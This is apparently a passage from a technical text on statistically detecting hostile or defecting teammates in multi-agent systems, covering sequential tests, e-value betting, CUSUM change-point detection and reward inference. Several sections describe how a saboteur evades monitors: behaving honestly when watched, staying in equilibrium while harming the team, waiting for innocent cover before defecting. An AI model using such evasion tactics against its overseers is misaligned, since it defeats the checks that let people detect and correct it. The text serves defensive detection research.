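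This calculation holds only if the adversary cares about the aisles. A saboteur that wants only to cut the power loses only the effort that honest members also make when it clears an aisle. A longer trial may therefore drive away as many honest members as saboteurs. The team would do better with a norm that interferes with the sabotage itself, such as having everyone hand in their key to the fuse box when they don't need it. This takes honest members a few minutes, but a saboteur that complies gives up the means of cutting the power.

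## How many observations a verdict needs

When the team asked everyone to check each aisle, every action became roughly twice as informative, so an observer should need about half as many actions to reach a verdict. The sooner it reaches one, the less damage a hostile teammate can do. The number of actions needed also depends on how sure the observer wants to be and on its rule for when to stop watching.

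### A running sum with two thresholds

The standard stopping rule is the sequential probability ratio test. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, presented it after developing it for quality control in factories. The observer keeps a running sum S of the log-likelihood ratios. In the aisle example with β = 2, every block adds 2 to the sum and every clearing subtracts 2. After each action, the observer compares S with two thresholds:

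- if S is at least U, it concludes that the teammate is adversarial;
- if S is at most −L, it concludes that the teammate is cooperative;
- otherwise, it watches another action.

The observer sets the thresholds by deciding how often it is willing to be wrong. If f is the probability of accusing a cooperative teammate and m is the probability of clearing an adversarial one, then:

U = ln((1 − m) / f)

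L = ln((1 − f) / m)

The first formula comes from the records that end in an accusation. Each is at least e^U times as probable from a hostile teammate as from a cooperative one, since S is the logarithm of that ratio. A hostile teammate produces one of these records with probability 1 − m and a cooperative one with probability f, so (1 − m) / f is at least e^U. The formula treats (1 − m) / f as equal to e^U, but the last action often carries S past the threshold, which usually makes errors rarer than planned.

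If the observer accepts a 1% risk of each error, both thresholds are ln 99, or about 4.6. Starting from even odds, the observer stops when the odds reach 99 to 1 in either direction.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as this one's needs fewer observations on average, whether the teammate is hostile or cooperative. Fixing the number of observations in advance wastes time on the many teammates whose conduct is clear early. Fauß, Poor and Zoubir (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes*, cite Wald's finding that a sequential test can halve the average number of observations.

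### Threshold divided by evidence per step

Suppose the teammate is hostile and each action adds D to the sum on average, where D is the evidence per step. After n steps, the expected sum is n × D. A result called Wald's identity extends this to an observer who decides when to stop from what it has seen so far, provided that the steps are independent and alike:

average sum at the verdict = average number of steps × D

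The sum at the verdict is usually close to the threshold, so:

average number of steps ≈ threshold / D

In the aisle example with β = 2, three more blocks than clearings are enough for a verdict, because they bring the sum to 6. Two more bring it only to 4, which is short of the required 4.6. The observer reaches the wrong verdict only about once in 400 cases, so the average sum at the verdict is 5.97, just under 6. Dividing this by the evidence per step, 1.52, gives an average of 3.9 steps.

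Suppose teammates are much less reliable, with β = 0.2, and the observer knows this. A hostile teammate blocks 55% of aisles and a cooperative one 45%. Each block adds only 0.2, so the observer needs a lead of 23, which takes 226 steps on average. The table compares the sequential test with a fixed-length one, in which the observer watches a set number of steps and goes by the majority. Both have an error rate of at most 1%.

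| β | Lead needed | Evidence per step | Average steps, sequential test | Steps, fixed-length test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.46 | 10.7 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.12 | 40 | about 87 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 0.02 | 226 | about 540 |

When β is small, the evidence per step is about β² / 2, so halving β roughly quadruples the number of steps a verdict needs. That number also varies a lot between cases. With β = 0.2, about one verdict in nine takes more than 400 steps.

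All these figures assume even odds at the start. If one teammate in a hundred is hostile, the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of loyalty, and an observer that stopped at those odds would clear everyone without watching them. To catch the hostile ones, it has to keep watching until the odds reach 99 to 1 in favour of hostility. With β = 2, that requires a lead of 5 blocks, which a hostile teammate reaches after 6.6 steps on average. With β = 0.2, it requires a lead of 46 blocks, which takes about 460 steps on average.

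### Teammates that fit neither hypothesis

The test is this efficient only if the teammate behaves as one of the two hypotheses describes. Fauß and colleagues note that a wrong model can greatly increase the number of observations needed. For example, a teammate that blocks half of all aisles at random is midway between the two hypotheses. The observer then takes an average of 9 steps to reach a verdict with β = 2 and 529 with β = 0.2, and the verdict is no better than chance. With β = 0.2, the sequential test loses nearly all its advantage over the fixed-length one.

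A hostile teammate may also vary its behaviour from step to step. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) replaces each hypothesis with a set of probability distributions, and an adversary who knows all past observations chooses one from the set at every step. The observer can still reach a verdict. In the worst case, the evidence per step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the closest pair of distributions, one from each set.

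Suppose honest teammates block at most 12% of aisles and hostile ones at least 20%, and all of them can change their rate whenever they like. The closest honest and hostile rates, 12% and 20%, give only 0.026 of evidence per step. An observer watching a hostile teammate could then take nearly 200 steps on average to reach a threshold of 4.6, compared with about 4 steps if the teammate blocks 88% of aisles. The result also requires that the honest and hostile sets don't overlap. If a hostile teammate can block as little as 12% of aisles, the closest distributions are identical and there is no limit on how long the observer may have to watch.

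### When watching longer doesn't help

If the honest and hostile objectives call for the same actions, as they do for the robot chef, the evidence per step is zero, so the sum never reaches a threshold.

More often, the objectives differ only in a few situations. Suppose a hostile teammate works exactly as an honest one does except when it is alone with the fuse box, which happens in one step in 100. Even if each of these steps adds 1.52 to the sum, the others add nothing, so the average is only 0.0152 per step and a verdict takes about 390 steps instead of 4. A saboteur that needs only one opportunity will already have cut the power by then.

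An observer in this position learns more by arranging situations in which a hostile teammate would probably act differently from a loyal one than by waiting for them to occur. A long record of good conduct should reassure the observer only to the extent that it includes such situations.

### Checking again and again

Another problem with conformity tests is that they often rely on p-values, which are valid if the observer fixes the number of observations in advance. But an observer worried about a teammate will want to check after every action, and each check is another chance to wrongly flag an honest teammate.

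Suppose the observer counts blocked aisles and flags any teammate whose count has a p-value below 0.01 against the honest rate of 12%. If it checks once, after 20 steps, it flags 0.6% of honest teammates, but if it checks after every step, it flags 2.3% of them by step 20. The share keeps rising with further checks and would eventually reach 100% if the observer never stopped. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares this repeated checking to p-hacking, the practice of reanalysing data until a result looks significant.

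They avoid the problem by using e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It can be thought of as the money held by an observer who starts with 1 unit and bets all of it against the teammate's honesty at every step. If the teammate is honest, the odds are fair or worse, so the observer cannot expect to make a profit.

The likelihood ratio is an e-value. With β = 2, a block multiplies it by 7.39 and a clearing multiplies it by 0.135. An honest teammate blocks with probability 0.119, so the average multiplier for an honest teammate is 0.119 × 7.39 + 0.881 × 0.135 = 1.

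Ville's inequality then limits false alarms. If the teammate is honest, the probability that the observer's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the observer watches. To see why, suppose the money reached 100 with a probability of more than 1 in 100. An observer who stopped betting at that moment would finish with more, on average, than the 1 unit it started with, which is impossible at fair odds. An observer who accuses at 100 can therefore check as often as it likes and still accuse at most 1% of honest teammates.

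This guarantee depends only on the description of honest conduct, so the observer can spread its money over several guesses about how an adversary might behave. If it bets half on a teammate that blocks 88% of aisles and the other half on one that blocks 50%, it can catch a hostile teammate that alternates between blocking and clearing. The first half rises and falls without growing, but the second half multiplies by about 2.4 each time the teammate blocks one aisle and clears another. If the teammate starts with a block, the total passes 100 at the eleventh step.

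### Betting against equilibrium

Gauthier and colleagues use such bets to test whether a group of players is in equilibrium, meaning that no player could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own behaviour. The observer must know what each player would have earned with other actions, but need not know which equilibrium the group is playing or what mixture of actions each player uses.

All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For each player and each action it could have taken, the observer calculates X after every round:

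X = payoff the player received − payoff it would have received from the other action

The others' actions stay the same in this comparison. In equilibrium, X can't be negative on average, because the player could then gain by always taking the other action. The observer bets that X will be negative and multiplies its money by:

1 − λ · X

λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. Suppose a player receives 0.3 when another action would have earned 0.9. Then X is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, and with λ = 0.5 the observer's money is multiplied by 1.3. If the player receives 0.7 in the next round when the other action would have earned 0.2, X is 0.5 and the money is multiplied by 0.75.

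The best λ depends on η (eta), the average amount the player could gain per round by switching. Against the least favourable pattern of payoffs, the best choice is λ = η. The observer doesn't know η, so Gauthier and colleagues spread the money evenly over all values of λ. The average number of rounds until the money reaches a threshold b is then at most:

12 · (ln b + ln(4/η) + ln 1.5) / η²

The square arises because the observer gains about η on average per unit staked and should stake only about η of its money, so its money grows at a rate proportional to η². Halving η therefore makes the wait at least four times as long, and no test is guaranteed to find arbitrarily small deviations by a fixed time. In the paper's simplest example, one player could gain exactly η in every round. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.5, the observer's money takes about 6,000 rounds to reach 20.

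The bound is very conservative. In one simulation with η = 0.05, a threshold of 40 and a fixed λ of 0.1, detection took about 775 rounds on average, while the formula gives about 40,700.

### Watching many teammates

An observer who watches many players and many alternative actions places many separate bets, and any of them may win by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore raise the threshold to:

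b = (total number of actions available to all players) / α

With 20 players and three actions each, there are 60 bets. At α = 0.2, each bet has to reach 300, instead of the 5 that a single bet would need. Each then has at most a 1 in 300 chance of wrongly reaching its threshold, so the chance that any of the 60 does is at most 0.2.

This correction adds little delay, because the waiting time depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Suppose the observer in the aisle example watches 20 teammates and wants at most a 1% chance of accusing any of the honest ones. The threshold for the likelihood ratio rises from 100 to 2,000, but with β = 2 the required lead rises only from three blocks to four. A hostile teammate reaches that lead after about 5 steps instead of 4.

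A less strict alternative limits the expected share of false alarms among alarms. Under this method, several weaker signals can together raise an alarm. With four bets and α = 0.2, the observer raises an alarm when one bet reaches 20 or two reach 10. This never takes longer than the strict method. A team might accept it if an alarm only starts an inquiry, but would probably prefer the strict method if an alarm means expulsion.

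### Testing a policy in changing situations

In most tasks the situation changes from step to step, and an action affects what happens later. This makes testing for equilibrium intractable, because the observer would need to know how the whole future would have gone if a player had acted differently. Gauthier and colleagues instead test whether each player follows a specified target policy, which for a team could describe honest conduct.

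The bet is again a likelihood ratio, now calculated from the probabilities in the current state, and the threshold is the number of players divided by α. For a deviating player, the average detection time is at most:

(ln b + C) / Σ μ(s) · KL(s)

KL(s) is the evidence per step in state s, μ(s) is how often the player is in that state, and C is the most that a single action can add to or subtract from the sum. The denominator is the average evidence per step over all states, so a verdict takes longer when revealing situations are rare. The frequencies μ(s) result from the deviating player's own policy, so an adversary that stays away from the fuse box whenever anybody might be watching lowers the denominator.

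The formula applies only if the target policy gives some probability to every action the adversary takes. If honest members never take a certain action, even by mistake, an observer who sees it once can reach a verdict. This is why clear rules that nobody breaks by accident are valuable.

### The experiments

Gauthier and colleagues first measured how often the test raises false alarms. They ran 300 simulations in which two players with two actions each played an equilibrium for 4,000 rounds. With a permitted false-alarm rate (α) of 20% and a bet size (λ) of 0.05, the test raised an alarm in 1% of the runs. The rate stayed below the permitted level for all 12 combinations of λ and α. The highest rate was 15.3%, which occurred with the largest bets and a limit of 20%.

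When both players deviated slightly, with η at about 0.033, the less strict method detected this 1.15 times as fast as the strict one. The difference was larger in a 20-player game of rock-paper-scissors, in which each player's payoff was its average result against all the others. Fifteen players chose each move with equal probability, while five played rock 60% of the time. The researchers also tried a shortcut: the observer used the first 50 rounds to pick the ten most promising bets, then dropped the other 50 bets.

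| Method | Mean rounds until the alarm | Mean rounds with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,025 | 1,438 |
| Less strict | 1,248 | 802 |

The observer has to choose the ten bets from rounds that it doesn't use again as evidence. Otherwise it would favour bets that had already been lucky.

The other two experiments tested adherence to a policy. In a small football game on a grid, an attacker mostly followed an equilibrium policy but sometimes played timidly. As the formula predicts, detection time was proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the share of timid play. The same relationship held in a chase on a 10 × 10 grid, even though the observer did not know ε and split its money among five guesses at its value.

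One run of the chase shows why it matters that the guarantee holds at every moment. The observer's money rose to 30 after eight moves, above the threshold of 20. The suspect's next move reduced it to 8, and two moves later it was below 8. An observer who checked only then would have found nothing conclusive, although the suspect was deviating.

The normal-form test assumes that players draw their actions independently from the same distribution in every round, so it doesn't strictly apply to a teammate who is still learning. Both tests also assume that any deviation was present from the start, so neither covers a teammate who starts working against the team partway through.

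### Departure from equilibrium and loyalty

In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, most of the alarms concerned the 15 players who chose evenly, not the five who favoured rock. These alarms were correct, because the test detects players who could gain by changing their behaviour. Since rock was played more often than the other moves, an even player could gain roughly 0.05 per round by always playing paper, while a biased player could gain only about 0.04. An observer who treated each alarm as an accusation would mainly have accused players who had not caused the imbalance. Similarly, a saboteur who blocks the best route in a warehouse may cause alarms about honest colleagues who keep trying to use it.

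Honest mistakes also count as departures from equilibrium. Suppose clearing an aisle is worth 1 to the team and blocking it is worth 0. A cooperative teammate with β = 2 blocks 12% of aisles, so it could gain 0.12 per step by always clearing. An observer with λ = 1 doubles its money at every block and loses nothing when the teammate clears. With two actions and α = 0.01, the threshold is 200, and eight blocks are enough to pass it. The test would therefore flag this cooperative teammate after about 67 steps. Gauthier and colleagues account for approximate equilibria by adding an allowance to X, but the observer then has to know how large honest mistakes usually are.

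The result also depends on whose payoffs the observer uses. If the observer scores a hostile teammate by the team's payoffs, every deliberate block counts against the teammate. If it uses the teammate's true payoffs, sabotage may be the teammate's best choice, in which case the test detects no departure from the best choice.

Even when the test uses the team's payoffs, a hostile teammate can do harm while staying in equilibrium. Suppose two workers carrying crates earn 1 if both use the wide door, 0.5 if both use the narrow door, and nothing if they choose different doors. A hostile worker always uses the narrow door, and its partner learns to follow. Neither can then gain by switching alone, so the test never flags the hostile worker, although the team earns half of what it could.

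A departure from a target policy can be an improvement. In the chase, the target policy was to wander at random, and the suspect departed from it by moving towards the prey. The predators win when any of them catches the prey, so the player that the test flagged was helping its side more than it would have by wandering at random.

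## Detecting a teammate who turns partway through a task

A teammate may work loyally for months and then turn against the team, perhaps because somebody has bribed it or because it has gained access to a critical system. A defection is a switch, partway through a task, from the team's objective to one opposed to it. Most methods, including the tests in the previous section, don't allow for this. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), methods that sort teammates into types typically assume that a teammate's type stays the same.

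### Why a good record delays detection

Suppose a teammate in the aisle example, with β = 2, works honestly for 100 steps and then defects. An observer using Wald's test would have cleared it after about four steps and stopped watching. An observer who keeps adding up the log-likelihood ratios does little better. On average, the sum falls by 1.52 with each honest step and rises by the same amount with each hostile one. It is therefore about −152 when the teammate defects, and needs another 100 steps to return to zero and about three more to reach the threshold of 4.6. After 1,000 honest steps, detection would take about 1,000 hostile ones.

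The sum compares only two explanations of the record, that the teammate was honest throughout and that it was hostile throughout. The observer also needs to consider a third, that the teammate was honest up to some step and hostile afterwards.

The first hostile step is the change point, and the detection delay is the number of steps from there to the alarm. A lower alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. The usual measure of false alarms is the mean time to false alarm, the average number of steps before an alarm if the teammate never defects. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when the change point is unknown and has no probability distribution. The longer a teammate stays honest, the more chances there are for a false alarm.

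### A sum that never falls below zero

The standard solution is the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give this formula for updating it after each action:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ_n), starting from W_0 = 0

Here ℓ_n is the log-likelihood ratio of the n-th action. The observer raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. In the aisle example, a block adds 2 to W and a clearing subtracts 2, but W never falls below zero, so clearings made while W is at zero don't offset later blocks.

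The table follows a teammate that defects at step 7. The threshold is 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | clear | clear | block | clear | clear | clear | block | block | clear | block | block | block |
| Plain sum | −2 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| CUSUM (W) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

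CUSUM raises an alarm at step 12, after six hostile steps, when the plain sum has only just returned to zero. W always equals the plain sum minus its lowest value so far. The time of that lowest value is also the most likely time of the defection. Here it comes after step 6, so the observer would correctly conclude that the teammate turned at step 7.

An older method, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest action. In the aisle example, it would have to raise an alarm at every block or at none. Xie and colleagues report that the chart gives the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens, which is useful if one hostile act can do all the damage. CUSUM does better when the change is small and the evidence has to accumulate.

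Xie and colleagues also show how much the threshold matters. In their illustration, the average of a noisy signal rises at step 500 by a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. CUSUM detects the change 60 steps later with a threshold of 2, but would have raised a false alarm at step 112 with a threshold of 1.

### Planning for the worst moment

The delay depends on when the teammate defects and on what it did beforehand. If it has just blocked two aisles by mistake, W is already at 4 and the alarm will come sooner. In 1971, Lorden proposed judging a detection rule by its worst-case average delay, taken over all change points and all histories before them. By this criterion, the best rule is the one with the shortest worst-case delay among those whose mean time to false alarm is at least γ (gamma). For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves W at zero.

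Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) credits Moustakides with proving in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any γ of at least 1. Pollak suggested a less pessimistic criterion that still assumes the worst change point but averages over the histories.

When false alarms are rare, the delay is roughly:

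delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the evidence per step from a hostile teammate. If the observer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 steps, ln γ is 6.9. The formula then gives about 4.5 steps with β = 2 and about 350 with β = 0.2. Neither figure depends on how long the teammate was honest.

This formula is only a first-order approximation, and it can be far from the true delay when each action gives little evidence. The next table gives exact averages for the aisle example, with the alarm set at the smallest lead of blocks over clearings that keeps the mean time to false alarm at 1,000 steps or more.

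| β | Lead needed | Mean time to false alarm | Average delay | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,520 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1,365 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,489 | 35 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 1,142 | 117 | 350 |

With β = 0.2, the true delay is about a third of the estimate. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) cites Lorden's result that a threshold of ln γ always keeps the mean time to false alarm at γ or above. But that threshold can be needlessly high: with β = 0.2, it would allow only one false alarm in about 60,000 steps. Two finer approximations show why:

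mean time to false alarm ≈ (e^b − b − 1) / D

delay ≈ (b − 1 + e^(−b)) / D

In general, the first formula uses the evidence per step from an honest teammate, but in the aisle example this equals the evidence per step from a hostile one. When D is small, W moves slowly even if the teammate is honest, so a lower threshold is enough to keep false alarms rare. With β = 0.2, a threshold of about 3.2 is enough, and the formula gives a delay of about 110 steps. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that under certain conditions these approximations become exact as hostile conduct comes to resemble honest conduct. It also shows that the classical guarantees weaken if an adversary can tune the change in its behaviour to the detector.

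### When the observer has a prior on the time of defection

Shiryaev's Bayesian approach, from 1963, gives each possible change point a probability. The observer then minimises the average delay while keeping the probability that the alarm comes before the defection below a limit α. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Quickest change detection with unknown parameters*, set out the calculation for the simplest prior, in which an honest teammate has the same probability ρ (rho) of defecting at every step. Written as the odds that the teammate has already defected, it is:

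new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × P(action | hostile) / P(action | cooperative)

The odds start at zero, and the observer raises an alarm when they reach (1 − α) / α. Adding ρ at every step works much like CUSUM's reset, because it stops the odds from falling towards zero during a long run of honest behaviour.

For the same 12 actions as before, with α = 5%, the result depends on ρ:

| Chance of defecting at each step | Probability of defection after step 12 | Further blocks needed for an alarm |
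|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31% | 2 |

When actions are this informative, a prior that is wrong by a factor of ten delays the alarm by only about a step. With β = 0.2, the same error could delay it by more than 100 steps.

A team with no record of past defections can only guess at ρ, but it may know when the risk is greatest and could raise ρ then, for example once a teammate receives the key to the fuse box. Lorden's criterion doesn't require a value for ρ, and it suits cases where an adversary chooses its moment carefully.

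Both approaches assume that the teammate stays hostile after turning. A saboteur may instead block three important aisles and go back to honest work. With β = 2 and a required lead of 4, those three blocks cannot trigger an alarm if W starts at zero. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* argues that the classical criteria may be unsuitable when detection after such an episode is too late to be useful. The observer should then maximise the chance of an alarm during the episode.

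### When the new objective is unknown

CUSUM needs a model of how the teammate will act once it is hostile, because it uses the probability of each action after the defection. One alternative is the generalised likelihood ratio, which takes each possible change point and fits the behaviour that best explains the actions after it. It works well, but its computing time grows with the square of the number of observations.

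Jarboui and Perchet's method uses a constant amount of computation at each step. If an alarm were due now, the change would probably have happened about one average detection delay ago. The method therefore estimates the old objective mainly from actions before that point and the new one mainly from actions since. It then uses both estimates in the CUSUM or Shiryaev calculation.

This causes two problems. Before any change, both estimates describe the same behaviour, so the log-likelihood ratio stays near zero instead of being negative, and a little noise can cause a false alarm. The method therefore subtracts a penalty that is larger when the estimates are more alike. After the change, new actions contaminate the estimate of the old objective, so the method gradually stops updating that estimate once the two estimates begin to diverge.

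In 500 simulations with weak evidence (0.3 per step), the detection delays were comparable to those of the generalised likelihood ratio, and the false alarm rate was close to the best possible. An alternative method that needed less computation learned the behaviour before the change from a sample of early observations, but it controlled false alarms poorly.

In what the researchers call the copycat agent problem, a simulated robot arm moves its hand to a target position and gets a new target each time it arrives. A second program, the copycat, watches the arm's states and actions and tries to infer the current target, without being told when it changes. In a run of 500 steps, the log-likelihood ratio was negative at the start of each task, settled around zero and became positive after the target changed. The arm's occasional random movements caused brief peaks, but these never pushed the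 CUSUM statistic over its threshold. The copycat's estimates of the target were more reliable than estimates based on only the last ten observations.

This test used a threshold of 50, which is very cautious. In the aisle example with β = 2, a hostile teammate would take about 33 steps to reach it.

The copycat requires a policy that describes how the arm would move towards any given target. When Jarboui and Perchet replaced the true policy with one learned from recordings, the estimates stopped improving towards the end of each task. An observer of a real team would usually depend on learned policies too. The new objective must also belong to the family of tasks that the observer has modelled, which for the arm means a position within its reach. The method can find an unexpected target, but it cannot represent an aim such as breaking the table.

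### Keeping a running error for each policy

A simpler approach is to keep a list of policies that a teammate might follow and check which one fits its recent actions. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, keep a running error for each policy on the list. If a policy gives the observed action a probability of p, its error at that step is 1 − p. Even an agent that follows the policy will produce some error, so the method subtracts an allowance:

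allowance = α · (expected error if the agent follows the policy) + (1 − α) · (expected error if it does not)

In this formula, α is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. The method assumes that an agent not following the policy chooses at random. As in CUSUM, the running error never falls below zero. When the current policy's error reaches a threshold, the observer switches to the policy with the lowest error.

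In the aisle example with β = 2 and α = 0.9, the allowance for the honest policy is 0.24. A block raises the running error by 0.64 and a clearing lowers it by 0.12, so offsetting one block takes more than five clearings. An honest teammate's error falls on average, but by only 0.03 per step. At α = 0.99 it falls by only 0.003 per step, which leaves almost no protection against a run of honest mistakes.

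Mridul and colleagues tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid where two predators had to catch two prey. Predator B switched its target every 100 steps without telling predator A, which had learned a suitable response to each of B's two policies. After a switch, the running error of the outdated policy rose quickly, while that of the new policy fell more slowly. With stricter settings, A detected switches sooner and correctly identified B's policy on a larger share of steps, but risked more false alarms.

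With this method, predator A earned an average of 90.0 points per episode, compared with 60.1 for a predator that trained against the same policy switches but couldn't track them. Its results also varied much less (a standard deviation of 18.8, compared with 53.0). But both of B's policies were on A's list, and B was trying to catch prey under both. The test therefore measured how well A adapted to a cooperative partner that switched policies. A hostile policy missing from the list would have been harder to identify.

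### Measuring how cooperative an agent is

In some tasks, cooperative and hostile behaviour can be told apart only over a sequence of actions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, trained a neural network to estimate an agent's degree of cooperation from a series of game images. They first trained a cooperative policy and a selfish one, then mixed them in different proportions to produce intermediate degrees of cooperation. The network learned only from examples of the two extremes, but its estimates for the mixtures rose almost in line with the true proportion of the cooperative policy.

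The number of states that had to be observed depended on the game. The researchers used sequences of 3 to 8 states in one game, where each player prefers a different fruit and a selfish player takes both. They used sequences of 40 to 70 states in the other, where players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. The main sign of selfishness in that game is how often a player fires.

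The network then played against opponents that alternated between cooperation and selfishness. An agent using the network's estimates earned more than one that always cooperated, and the two players together earned more than when the agent was always selfish. Accuracy fell when the opponent switched quickly, because the opponent might change again before the agent had noticed the last change and adjusted.

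Smoothing contributes to this delay. In the apple game, the running estimate moved only 2% of the way towards each new estimate. Even if the network detected a change immediately, the running estimate would take about 34 steps to cover half the distance and about 114 to cover nine-tenths. The network also took the last 50 states as input, most of which would still show the old behaviour just after a switch.

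A low score in these games means that an agent ignores the other's reward, not that it wants the other to fail. An observer using such a score to look for defection could not tell a teammate that had become selfish from one that had begun to sabotage the team.

### Innocent reasons for a change

All these methods detect changes in behaviour, but loyal teammates change their behaviour too. Mridul and colleagues mention agents that are still learning, a football defender who joins a counter-attack, and agents whose beliefs about their surroundings have changed.

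Behaviour can change while the task stays the same. In another of Jarboui and Perchet's experiments, a robot hand had to push an object to a target position. It first reached for the object, with a movement that looked much the same whatever the target, and then began to push. Their method detected a change between the two phases, although the target had not moved. This helped the copycat, because the pushing revealed more about the target than the reaching did. But an observer who treated every detected change as a defection would have wrongly accused the robot, which was still doing the same task.

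Innocent changes are likely to outnumber defections. Suppose an observer watches 1,000 teammates for 1,000 steps each, with β = 2 and a required lead of 4. One teammate defects. Ten others start a new job that the observer doesn't know about, stacking crates in the aisles, so they block as often as a saboteur would. The observer can expect about 220 false alarms from teammates whose behaviour has not changed. Raising the lead to 7 reduces these to fewer than one on average and lengthens the delay only from 5 steps to 9. But the ten reassigned teammates still trigger alarms, because their behaviour has changed. Only about one alarm in twelve is then for the defector, and a higher threshold would hardly improve that.

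To separate these cases, the observer has to look beyond the teammate's own actions, starting with what else happened around the estimated change point. If a new assignment began then, the observer should judge the later actions by what that job requires. If there was a spill, other members who use the same aisles will probably have changed their behaviour too. Learning tends to be gradual and to reduce mistakes, so W usually stays near zero, though a teammate trying out a new method may do worse for a while.

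An adversary can use the same excuses if it waits to be reassigned before it defects. To test for this, the observer could return the teammate to its old job for a few steps. A loyal teammate would go back to clearing aisles, while a hostile one would have to keep blocking or stop the sabotage until the trial ended.

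## Whether a teammate's reward function can be recovered from joint play

The methods so far mostly choose among objectives or policies that the observer specified beforehand. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain the teammate's behaviour. If this worked perfectly, the observer could see directly whether the teammate gains when the team fails. But very different rewards can explain the same behaviour, even if the observer's model of the teammate's rationality is correct.

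### From behaviour to a reward

The usual approach describes situations by features, such as aisles cleared and metres walked, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. According to *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent that maximises the reward under the right weights should accumulate the same discounted total of each feature, on average, as the observed agent. The observer can guess some weights, compute the best policy for them, compare the totals and adjust the weights until the totals match.

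Many rewards pass this test. If all the weights are zero, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero fits any behaviour. Or suppose a worker receives a bonus of 5 for entering the storeroom and loses it, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. The bonus and the loss cancel out, so the worker behaves as it would without them. Such additions are called potential-based shaping, and they can't be detected by observing the worker in a single setting, however long the observation lasts.

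### When the best action depends on somebody else

Recall the two workers carrying crates, who earn the team 1 if both use the wide door, 0.5 if both use the narrow one and nothing otherwise. Which door is better for worker A depends on what worker B does, so the observer needs an assumption about how their choices fit together. The main candidates are:

- Nash equilibrium: no member could do better by changing only its own behaviour.
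- Quantal response equilibrium: each member follows the Boltzmann formula and values each action by its average result, given how often the others take each of theirs.
- Joint optimum: the members choose the combination of actions that is best for the team.

Suppose both workers always use the narrow door. If the observer assumes a joint optimum, they can't both be loyal, because the team would earn twice as much if both used the wide door. But if it assumes a Nash equilibrium, both could be loyal, because neither could raise the team's reward by switching alone. In a quantal response equilibrium with β = 2, two loyal workers would each use the wide door about 80% of the time, so a long record of both using the narrow door would be strong evidence against two loyal workers playing this equilibrium.

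Researchers have used other assumptions too. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes work on online advertising auctions that assumes only that bidders learn well enough to have no regret in the long run. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) compared several assumptions by having agents play a simulated ball game with the rewards recovered under each. In one setting, an agent using a reward from a general-sum method won 32% of games and lost 36% against an agent using a reward from a method that assumed pure conflict. In some other settings, neither agent could score with its learned reward.

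### Loyal, selfish and indifferent rewards for the same play

Now suppose both workers always use the wide door, and the observer assumes a Nash equilibrium. The table shows four possible rewards for A.

| A's reward | Both wide | A narrow, B wide | A wide, B narrow | Both narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal: the team's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Selfish: 1 for using the wide door | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
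| Constant: always zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile: 2 for using the wide door, minus the team's reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |

All four rewards explain A's behaviour, because B always uses the wide door and A does at least as well there as at the narrow one. The last two columns describe situations that never arise. The observer can rule out only rewards that make A worse off at the wide door. For example, pure hostility, which is the team's reward with its sign reversed, would give A −1 at the wide door and 0 at the narrow one.

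The feasible reward set contains every combination of rewards, one for each team member, under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, recommend estimating the whole set and choosing a single reward later, when the application may provide a reason for the choice. An observer worried about sabotage can then check whether the set includes hostile rewards. If it does, the evidence doesn't rule out hostility, even if a method that returns only one reward returns a friendly one.

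### Why one equilibrium is not enough

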